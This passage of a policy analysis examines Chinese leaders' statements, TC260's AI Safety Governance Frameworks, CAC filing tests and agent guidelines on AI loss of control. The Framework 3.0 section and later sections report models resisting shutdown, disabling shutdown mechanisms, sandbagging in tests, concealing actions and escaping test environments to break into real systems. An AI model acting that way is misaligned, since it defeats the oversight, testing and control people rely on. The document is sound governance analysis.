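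Xi's other points also limit what one can conclude. He put economic growth and open-source development first. Directly after the sentence on human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), repeats the sentence on misuse and human control almost in full but omits the line on loss of control, which specialists found most significant. Whoever prepared the summary evidently did not think foreign governments needed to see that line.

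MIRI updated its memo that month to report that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair paraphrase of a call to forestall loss of control, but it makes the speech sound more alarmed than it was. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, described a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their remarks, but that it was prominent in this speech. A few days earlier, Xi had also discussed AI safety at more length than usual at a national science conference. Lu argued that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and that their view changed as the models approached the frontier. She also thought that China wanted to look like a credible leader to foreign audiences who worry about AI, and left open whether the change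 was strategic or opportunistic.

### Have the warnings become more specific?

The table sets out the statements in order.

| Statement | Main audience | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, UN ambassador, July 2023 | Foreign diplomats | Yes | Autonomous killing by machines |
| Third Plenum Decision, July 2024 | Party and state officials | No | No |
| Ding Xuexiang, executive vice premier, January 2025 | Foreign politicians and executives | No | No |
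| Xi at the Politburo, April 2025 | Senior officials, then the public through Xinhua | No | No |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Foreign leaders and the Chinese public | Yes | Yes |

Xi's language has become more specific. He spoke of human control in 2023, of unprecedented but unnamed risks in April 2025, and of malicious use and loss of control in 2026. Chinese official language as a whole has changed less, because Zhang had said much of this, and more vividly, three years earlier. The main change is that a more senior leader is now saying it, which matters in China.

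Even the Shanghai speech is vague compared with the writings of Western scientists or the safety frameworks of China's own regulators. Xi did not explain how people might lose control of an AI system or how bad the result could be, and he did not mention superintelligence, biological weapons or human extinction. He did ask countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously. Arcesati thought this might be a sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as their effects on society. But she found it unclear from the speech and other policy signals whether China's leaders worry about misalignment as AI safety researchers understand it.

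The audiences in the table make these statements harder to use as evidence of private belief. The two that mention loss of control were speeches at international meetings, while the Decision and the April 2025 summary, which direct Chinese officials, mention no scenario. A sceptic could say that Beijing talks about runaway AI mainly to foreigners. That suspicion is weaker because Xi also raised loss of control with the Politburo in January 2026, though only in general terms, and because Xinhua published the whole Shanghai speech in Chinese, which officials would study.

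China's leaders could have made these statements without meaning them, because doing so required no sacrifice. Xi gave up nothing by warning of loss of control. Still, the claim that China's leaders do not see catastrophic risk now needs qualifying, because the most powerful of them has publicly named the danger and asked for measures against it. A more defensible claim is that they regard it as one of many risks, somewhere near epidemics and financial crises, and have not indicated how likely they think it is.

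### Whose control?

"Controllable" (可控) has been a common word in Chinese AI policy since at least 2018, when the Politburo first discussed making AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan found that for years the context suggested it referred more to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology than to the behaviour of AI systems. At the April 2025 session, Xi used the same word when he called for AI chips and software that were "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which means free of foreign suppliers who might cut China off. Arcesati adds political control and cybersecurity to the possible meanings.

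"Human control" is harder to read this way. In the Shanghai speech, Xi spoke of humanity (人类) controlling AI, and he had opened by asking how people should live with machines that think. Premier Li Qiang has likewise told an audience that AI must remain a tool that humans harness and control, LINE Today reported. A model that nobody could shut down would not be "under human control", even if it ran on a Chinese chip that counted as "independent and controllable".

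The phrase can still cover more than the ability to correct or switch off a machine. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay on AI, which Arcesati reads as extending human control to include preserving human judgment and power. People could lose control in that sense by leaving too many decisions to AI, even if no AI resisted them. Western researchers who write about superintelligence usually mean a more sudden loss of control.

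Xi also did not say which humans should control AI. In China, the institutions that would control it belong or answer to the Party, and Party leaders may see little difference between AI that obeys people and AI that obeys the Party. They can want political control and still sincerely worry about runaway AI, because a ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power has an obvious reason to fear a machine that ignores orders. For this reason, some outsiders have even assumed that the Party would never allow anyone to build AGI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, disagreed after the April 2025 session. She judged that Chinese policymakers tacitly supported whatever people end up calling AGI, provided that it was economically useful and had "basic safety mechanisms".

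## Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Specialists working under China's internet regulator have tried to explain how people might lose control of AI, which Xi did not do. The standards committee TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists the risks of AI, proposes measures against them and advises developers and users. In 2024 the committee described loss of control as something that might happen in the future, but by 2026 it was describing models that had reportedly refused to shut down.

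The frameworks are good evidence that Chinese regulators and the experts around them recognize the danger of losing control of AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone in China has worked out what to do about it.

### Framework 1.0: a possible future

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are flaws in the technology itself, such as biased training data, and half come from its use. Loss of control is the last of the 26, listed under "ethical risks" after discrimination and the disruption of "traditional social order". The official English text warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

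The Chinese text is more tentative. According to The Straits Times, TC260 said only that such a development could not be ruled out. The scenario also mixes self-awareness with gathering resources and resisting correction. An AI system could do both without being self-aware, so self-awareness adds little to the danger.

TC260 was more concrete about misuse. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It asked developers to keep sensitive information about these weapons out of training data, and to get better at tracing what customers ultimately use their systems for. The newsletter AI Safety in China credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

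TC260 also listed very different risks, such as threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated content. Its list of AI's inherent safety risks included the possibility that "certain countries" would use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software, which is a complaint about American policy.

### Framework 2.0: a sudden leap

In September 2025 TC260 made the scenario more specific. According to The Straits Times, loss of control in the new version might begin with a sudden "leap" in intelligence, bigger than anyone expected. The AI would then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. A leap would make the danger harder to manage because people would have little time to notice and respond.

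The committee also added a principle to the four in the original framework: "trusted application, preventing loss of control". This moved loss of control from the end of a list of risks to the principles at the front. The CAC's website later carried an expert's interpretation of the principle. According to The Straits Times's summary, the expert said it was meant to guard against loss of control that threatened human survival and development, and referred to a scenario of AI "breaking loose".

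Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, citing weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. These are experts' readings, not official policy, but regulators would be unlikely to publish an interpretation about human survival if they thought the idea absurd. Sheehan and Singer consider such explainers a useful but imperfect guide to how influential scholars understand the text.

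The drafters had also thought more about how terrorists might learn to make weapons. Sheehan and Singer report a warning about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. However, one of the proposed countermeasures, in almost the same words as the year before, was to exclude sensitive data from training, which would not stop a model from looking the information up.

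Framework 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from these models to products built on them, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

Other Chinese institutions considered loss of control less urgent. AI Safety in China describes a major state-affiliated think tank's comprehensive safety report, which acknowledged that AGI might escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. In May 2026 a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cited Framework 2.0 as a sign that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but thought that officials "haven't made up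 their mind" about it.

### Framework 3.0: reported behaviour

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the bodies that helped draft the framework, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The same process drives the race in *AI 2027*. The preface raises the question of whether AI's speed and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance, but does not predict that this will happen. The leap in Framework 2.0 was hypothetical, whereas Framework 3.0 describes the acceleration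 as already under way.

In a special box, TC260 also cites industry reports of models behaving in ways nobody intended. According to these reports, some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and changed or disabled the means of shutting them down. Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments to get better scores and entered real systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results less reliable.

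The box does not name any models. The Straits Times reports that, in the months before the box was published, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test. Chinese regulators therefore had both a foreign and a domestic example.

TC260 now classifies this behaviour as a flaw in the models themselves, in the same group as false statements and weak safeguards. The 2024 framework treated loss of control as a future ethical problem and made nobody in particular responsible for solving it. Classifying it as a model flaw makes it a present problem for developers to solve. The current framework puts the larger danger, AI leaving human control altogether, in a separate class of "derivative" risks, which covers the effects of AI on society.

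Two other entries bear on loss of control. The first says that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, might form the intention to attack a computer network while it has a legitimate task, and then do so without anyone's instruction. TC260 warns that in severe cases this could cause sudden, large-scale cybersecurity incidents. The second entry attributes unreliable safeguards partly to insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐) during training, which leaves a model without a proper grasp of its safety rules. Arcesati could not tell from Xi's speech whether China's leaders worry about misalignment. Framework 3.0 evidently treats it as a risk, at least in the sense of models that pursue a goal by breaking rules and deceiving their testers.

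The principle on preventing loss of control has also changed since Xi spoke in Shanghai. In wording that closely follows his speech, TC260 now calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". But TC260 had adopted the principle ten months before Xi used the phrase "loss of control" about AI, so its specialists may have influenced the leadership before they began to quote it. The dates do not prove this.

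The first principle in Framework 3.0 promises timely action against risks to "human survival and development", words missing from the same principle in 1.0. Framework 3.0 also promises to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks (灾难性风险) from AI. This is unusually direct language for a Chinese regulatory document, but a promise to study norms does not commit anyone to adopting them. The same sentence makes the innovative development of AI the "first priority". Framework 3.0 still lists the complaint about export controls among the inherent safety risks.

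### How the grading works

A regulator that takes all these risks seriously has to decide which systems need the most attention. Framework 1.0 had only the concept of grading AI systems. TC260 set out principles for grading their risks in 2.0, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. The grade depends on three factors:

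- the application scenario, or what people use the system for;
- its level of intelligence;
- the scale on which people use it.

The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. In Framework 3.0, TC260 names the same three factors, gives grading its own annex, and says countermeasures should match the grade.

In an invented example, an electricity company uses AI to restore power after faults. The application is sensitive because a mistake could injure workers or cut off a hospital. In the first version, the system suggests the likely cause of a fault to an engineer in one town, who decides what to do. The system has little autonomy and few people depend on it, so a grader might call the risk moderate. The company then lets the system plan repairs and operate switches by itself across a province. The application is the same, but the system's level of intelligence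 and the scale have risen, so the grade might rise to major or extremely serious.

The higher grade should bring stricter measures. The company might have to get an engineer's approval before the system operates a switch, or install a way to disconnect the system immediately. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the approach as a "dynamic balance" in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Developers should take stronger precautions when they find a higher risk, and regulators can ask less of them when the risk is lower.

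Grading a risk requires someone to decide how much each of the three factors counts. Sheehan and Singer found the system in 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Framework 2.0 left the details to each industry's regulators, who were supposed to adapt the system. In the example, the energy regulator would have to decide how much autonomy turns a considerable risk into a major one.

The grading is also less suited to dangers that arise before a model is in use. Two of the three factors describe how people use a system, so a new model in a developer's laboratory, with no customers or application yet, could get a low grade on both even if it were the most capable model in the country. Some of the behaviour that TC260 describes in Framework 3.0 took place during tests. A regulator could correct for the low grades by giving the level of intelligence much more weight, and the wording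 in 3.0 leaves room for further factors. But the title of the formal standard that TC260 began to prepare after 2.0 refers, in SESEC's translation, to grading AI "application", which suggests that uses will remain the main concern.

### Measures against loss of control

The measures in Framework 1.0 hardly addressed the scenario it described. Its first measure for the group of ethical risks that included uncontrollable AI was to filter training data and check outputs. That may reduce discrimination, but it would do little against a system that copies itself to other computers. Elsewhere, TC260 asked developers to remove features that people might abuse and to keep AI systems within a preset scope, which is more relevant to loss of control.

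Framework 2.0 was more practical. Its new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and called for a control system at "critical stages" so that people would keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that the framework also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when something goes wrong, while one-click control lets a person stop it. According to Geopolitechs, companies were also to have a way to restore an earlier version of a model during research and development.

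An engineer could build all of these, but the phrase "extreme situations" is too vague for an operator to know when to use them. Emergency controls also work only if the model cannot disable them, and a year later TC260 reported that some models had disabled their shutdown mechanisms. Safety tests are similarly unreliable if a model can recognise them and hide its abilities.

Testing is nevertheless central to Framework 3.0. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the plans in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news site 央广网. Companies would assess their own systems, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks. The tests would change as the technology developed.

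Another official in the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. These are more ordinary problems than loss of control, so if regular tests for them do not yet exist, reliable tests for loss of control are probably further off.

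TC260 gives far more space to agents than to runaway AI. In the Chinese text of 3.0, the annex on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages, while the technical measures against all the derivative risks, including AI leaving human control, take up about one. Companies already sell agents, and the ways agents can go wrong are easier to describe. Someone might steal an agent's credentials, give it too much access, mislead its planning or corrupt its memory. Better control of agents could also help prevent a larger loss of control, since an AI system needs access and tools to do much harm. The CAC and other bodies had already issued separate guidelines on agents in May 2026.

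The frameworks still lack the strongest kinds of safeguard. They set no capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add protection or stop. TC260's three grading factors are not thresholds, though Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has proposed some. The frameworks recommend tests, but they are not binding, so TC260 cannot use them to require testing or to make a developer stop training or withdraw a model. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated, although Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

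### Guidance as a yardstick

State media can make the frameworks sound more official than they are. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, attributes Framework 2.0 to "the Chinese government", but TC260 released it with China's computer emergency response centre, another body under the CAC. Companies also took part in the drafting, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements.

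When Framework 3.0 came out, a CCTV interviewer asked Wen how a document without legal force could get companies to act. Wen replied that regulators could use it as a ruler (尺子) to measure companies, so companies had better meet it first, and that doing so would also earn customers' trust. The English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), has "benchmark" instead of "ruler" and says that regulators "may follow" the framework.

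Wen is a legal scholar who does not speak for the CAC, and the reply was about what regulators can do, not what they have done. It is still plausible, because the CAC already expects generative AI models to meet a nominally voluntary standard before public launch, so Chinese companies have reason to take its guidance seriously. But a framework is harder to use this way than a standard. An official can check whether a chatbot refuses a list of forbidden questions, but would struggle to measure whether a company has done enough to prevent a sudden leap in intelligence.

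The frameworks are more likely to gain force through the technical standards that follow them. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. TC260 invited organisations to help draft the grading standard ten days after releasing Framework 2.0. If China developed standards on loss of control as quickly, the frameworks' lack of legal force would matter less.

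So far the evidence points to priorities other than loss of control. The standards that Sheehan and Singer reported as finished and in effect by October 2025 covered labels on AI-generated content. A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. AI Safety in China describes them as a foundation for emergency response, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks, so an operator whose model resisted shutdown would have to adapt a general procedure.

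## What Chinese law requires, and its concern with political security

The CAC, TC260's parent agency, can stop a company from releasing an AI model, which TC260's frameworks cannot do. Since August 2023, the CAC has required a filing (备案) for public generative AI services. The filing is in practice a licence, because a company cannot launch a service until the CAC accepts it.

The third part of the recklessness claim, that China lacks rules and bodies that could act on catastrophic risk, is wrong in its simplest form, because China has binding rules on AI and a regulator that enforces them. It is harder to tell whether the regulator looks for catastrophic risk.

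### How a model reaches the public

The Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but exempt models that a company or institute builds and uses without offering them to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

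A company that has trained a new chatbot first tests it in-house, following the main standard for generative AI. The version TC260 published in February 2024 requires staff to check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Staff then write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 of the standard's risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. The model must answer 90% of those acceptably.

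One further test requires the model to decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Another requires it to answer at least 95% of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there test the model and pass the application to Beijing for a final review. According to Singer and Sheehan, specialised CAC teams have audited companies, focusing heavily on whether models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. The agency accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan interpret as growing confidence that Chinese companies can control what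 their models say. They also suggest that regulators may now see chatbots as less threatening than social media, since a bad answer about Taiwan reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

After the launch, the company must label what the model produces. Since September 2025, the rules have required visible notices and hidden labels in the file's metadata. If the model produces illegal content, the company has to remove it and correct the model, and regulators can suspend the service.

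### What the tests leave out

Of the 31 risks in the standard, eight come under core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical advice. The core socialist values group includes terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion, so it is not purely political.

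The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with biological weapons. An assessor might count instructions for making a nerve agent as promoting terrorism, but the test would show only whether the chatbot gave the instructions when asked, not whether the model had the knowledge or whether a determined user could extract it. The 2024 version did tell developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of models to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

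A company could thus satisfy the CAC without finding out whether its model is dangerous in this sense. The measures also exempt models that the public cannot use, so they do not cover an AI system that escapes from a laboratory before release, which is how many Western AI-risk scenarios begin.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency plan

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first to give AI an article of its own. Law professor Zou Xuegeng quotes the article's first paragraph in a *Guangming Daily* piece that *Qiushi* reprinted. The paragraph directs the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a statutory basis for supervising AI safety but places no duty on developers.

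The same amendment raised the maximum fine to ten million yuan, about $1.4 million, for network operators whose neglect of cybersecurity duties has especially serious consequences. Individuals can be fined up to one million yuan. A developer whose model broke into other computers might face such a fine, but only after the harm was done.

Courts also act after harm has occurred. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges that developers and users of AI are generally liable only if they are at fault, and that judges should consider how autonomous and transparent a system was. Zou's examples are cloned voices and face-swapped videos. Fear of lawsuits may make companies more careful about such uses, but a company cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic that AI helped cause.

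The 2025 national emergency plan is more directly relevant because it requires officials to monitor AI safety risks, but it does not provide for licensing or testing models. Concordia AI saw the plan's mention of AI as a step towards more concrete measures, but noted that detailed measures for frontier AI had not yet appeared.

### The guidelines on AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT jointly issued "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents, which address loss of control more directly than the filing tests do. The Straits Times reports that developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The three bodies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. Users are to have the final say over decisions that an agent makes by itself.

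These guidelines probably do not bind developers on their own, although the newspaper calls them requirements. They are "opinions", which are policy documents and not department rules. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the opening presents the text as a way to carry out the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) likewise describes "high-level opinions" that prepare for regulation. The CAC could still ask about agents when it reviews a filing, and a later rule could make the guidelines binding.

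In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that AI agents' autonomy and wide permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and uncontrolled behaviour, so the government needed the Opinions to coordinate development and security. The official also cited the State Council's target that more than 70% of people and organisations should be using AI agents and similar products by 2027.

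Six months later, Xinhua still listed out-of-control behaviour among the dangers of agents, in an article that the CAC republished. It described these dangers as an obstacle to using agents on a large scale. A company that wants to sell agents has good reason to fix such faults, but only those that customers notice.

The authorities used much stronger powers on agents when they saw a threat to China's strategic position. Just over two weeks before the guidelines appeared, foreign investment reviewers blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo it, according to the policy briefing *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

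### Chen Yixin's six risks

In his September 2026 essay Chen Yixin, the state security minister, put the six risks in this order, according to a Chinese reprint:

1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" on China.
2. Cyberattacks. AI can find vulnerabilities in bulk and link them into complex attacks, which endangers critical infrastructure.
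3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence services gather data with AI, Chinese users feed sensitive information to foreign products, and outsiders can take over devices through open-source agents.
4. Technological imbalance. Certain countries use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions amplify bias and make it hard to say who is responsible, while the law lags behind.
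6. Warfare. AI has gone from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen's second risk overlaps with what Western developers call catastrophic misuse, since an attack on a power grid could kill many people. But most of the six risks come from foreign governments and other enemies using AI against China. The list does not include AI escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

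Chen runs an intelligence service and his list reflects its work, so it doesn't show that the rest of the government ignores loss of control. The CAC's own journal discussed the problem the same month, in a commentary that treated two events at OpenAI as warnings about AI security. In July one of the company's models, which the commentary called out of control (失控), had broken into Hugging Face. In August OpenAI had slowed some of its work on another model, Astra, because the model might have reached a "critical" safety threshold. The commentary was also partly advertising, since it pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help deal with the break-in.

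Chen's proposals could help against more risks than he lists. According to China Daily, he wants stricter security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning. He also wants more research on chips and software, which addresses dependence on foreign suppliers rather than unsafe AI. He calls for faster work on laws that cover AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could apply to models inside laboratories, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

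### Does "safety" mean Party control?

Alex Colville argues that *anquan* in company pledges means political security first. His argument is stronger when applied to the filing system. The CAC's auditors concentrate on political answers, so a model that gave uncensored answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would probably fail. Nobody has to test whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid, so a model with that ability could pass. On this view, the Chinese AI rules that Western observers cite as evidence of caution about catastrophic risk are mostly censorship rules.

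The usual reply is that regulators can use the same powers for other purposes. The CAC set up its registry in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and adapted it for generative AI a year later. According to Singer and Sheehan, its officials learned from the earlier rules which information to demand from companies and which interventions were technically feasible. The agency might only have to change a standard to make developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of 24 current and future standards, which proposed new ones on loss of control, safety alignment and risk assessment. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone had started writing a proposed guide on safeguards against loss of control.

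This reply is right about the law, but it understates the practical difficulty. An official with a list of questions can check a chatbot's politics in an afternoon, whereas measuring what a skilled attacker could do with a model takes specialists and substantial computing power. The Asia Society found no Chinese body with both the expertise for this and the authority to act on the results. The review also comes at the end of development, too late for risks that arise during training. Singer and Sheehan's account of the audits includes no case of the CAC refusing or withdrawing a model because of a dangerous capability, which would be the best evidence that it had used its powers against catastrophic risk.

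The third part of the recklessness claim is therefore true in a narrower form. China can block a model, but its rules do not require anyone to check for catastrophic risk first.

### California and New York

Two American states take almost the opposite approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control, and it applies to models that companies use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report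 incidents within 72 hours.

Neither California nor New York approves models before release or sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Their laws name the danger but leave most decisions to the developer, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may be within the law. In China, the CAC decides whether a model can be released, but it mainly tests for other risks, such as those to political security.

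### The planned AI law

A national AI law could close the gap, but China has been slow to write one. Singer and Sheehan report that the government postponed a comprehensive law after ChatGPT appeared, when it wanted Chinese companies to catch up, and instead amended its existing rules piece by piece. In March 2025 the national legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

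The plans have since regained some urgency. In its legislative plan for 2026, the State Council called for faster progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses. The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation. Sun promised only research, and his ministry does not draft domestic AI rules. Chen asked for faster legislation a month later but, in China Daily's account, did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities or for a power to halt training.

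## Development first as evidence of tolerance for risk

China has been quicker to spread AI through its economy than to write an AI law. This seems to support the second part of the recklessness claim, that its leaders see the danger but rank it below growth. The inference has three steps:

1. China's leaders put the development of AI first.
2. Faster development raises catastrophic risk.
3. So China's leaders accept a higher catastrophic risk.

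The evidence for the first step is strong. The second step depends on what kind of development the government is speeding up, and the third depends on what its leaders believe.

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

In its 2017 plan, the State Council set out to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan describe the next few years as a time of heavy investment and very little regulation, which they attribute to officials' belief that China had to catch up. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. But leaders then mostly thought of AI as a set of separate tools, such as speech recognition and surveillance cameras, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how they would weigh the risks of more general systems.

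The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 as a continuation of the same strategy. The State Council (2025) wants AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminal devices include AI-enabled phones, computers, cars and household appliances, so China could get part of the way to these targets as people replace their old phones.

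The Chinese government has separate plans for using AI in particular industries. The energy plan, which CSET translated, includes using it to predict equipment failures, balance the supply of renewable power with demand, and replace workers in dangerous mining jobs. In the manufacturing plan, also translated by CSET, the government says it wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

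AI Plus includes safety but does not make it prominent. Safety is the fourteenth numbered point, after chips, data, open-source software and training for specialists. The State Council also wants more tolerance for trial and error in new uses of AI.

The five-year plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026 gives AI a much larger role than the 2021 plan did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the earlier plan. In Euclera's English translation of the new plan, the government also promises the monitoring, warning and response systems that Xi had asked for in April 2025. It says it will manage AI risks over a system's whole life cycle and deepen research on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. The plan sets no figures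 or deadlines for these promises, whereas AI Plus gives officials percentages to reach by set years.

TC260 puts all these priorities into one sentence of Framework 3.0. It promises to give development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), then makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点) of governance. Taken literally, the sentence contradicts itself, since one of two equal things cannot come first. One can reconcile the phrases by treating development as the aim of AI policy in general and risk prevention as the particular job of regulators, but the sentence still gives little help to an official who has to choose between the two.

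Under the clearer principles that follow, regulators should tolerate mistakes and let companies try new technology in "sandboxes", where officials can contain the risks, but must hold a "safety bottom line" (安全底线). This gives development priority up to a limit. TC260 does not define that limit, although it mentions dangers to the public, national security and human survival.

Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They added that Beijing might be starting to give safety real weight, because its experts had begun to work out technical countermeasures.

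China's leaders do not always put growth first. Between 2020 and 2022 the government stopped the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. The leaders will therefore give up a good deal of growth when they think Party control is at stake. Singer and Sheehan describe no case in which the leaders gave up growth to reduce a catastrophic risk from AI.

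### Spreading AI and racing to superintelligence

The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. A power company that uses an existing model to predict turbine failures, for example, does not bring superintelligence any closer. Most of the dangers of such rapid adoption also differ from those in *AI 2027*. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, expects China to be among the first countries to face large labour-market changes and other social problems from AI.

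Adoption can still add to catastrophic risk. If AI agents operate switches in many power grids, a fault or a cyberattack can do more damage. Wide use also brings in revenue that companies can spend on more capable models. The government supports frontier development directly as well. The five-year plan includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which developers could use to train frontier models.

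The Chinese state's aims for general AI are less clear. In the five-year plan, the government encourages work on AI agents and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". According to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, this is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks the cautious verb "explore" suggests that Beijing doubts that current methods are the only route to more general AI, or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

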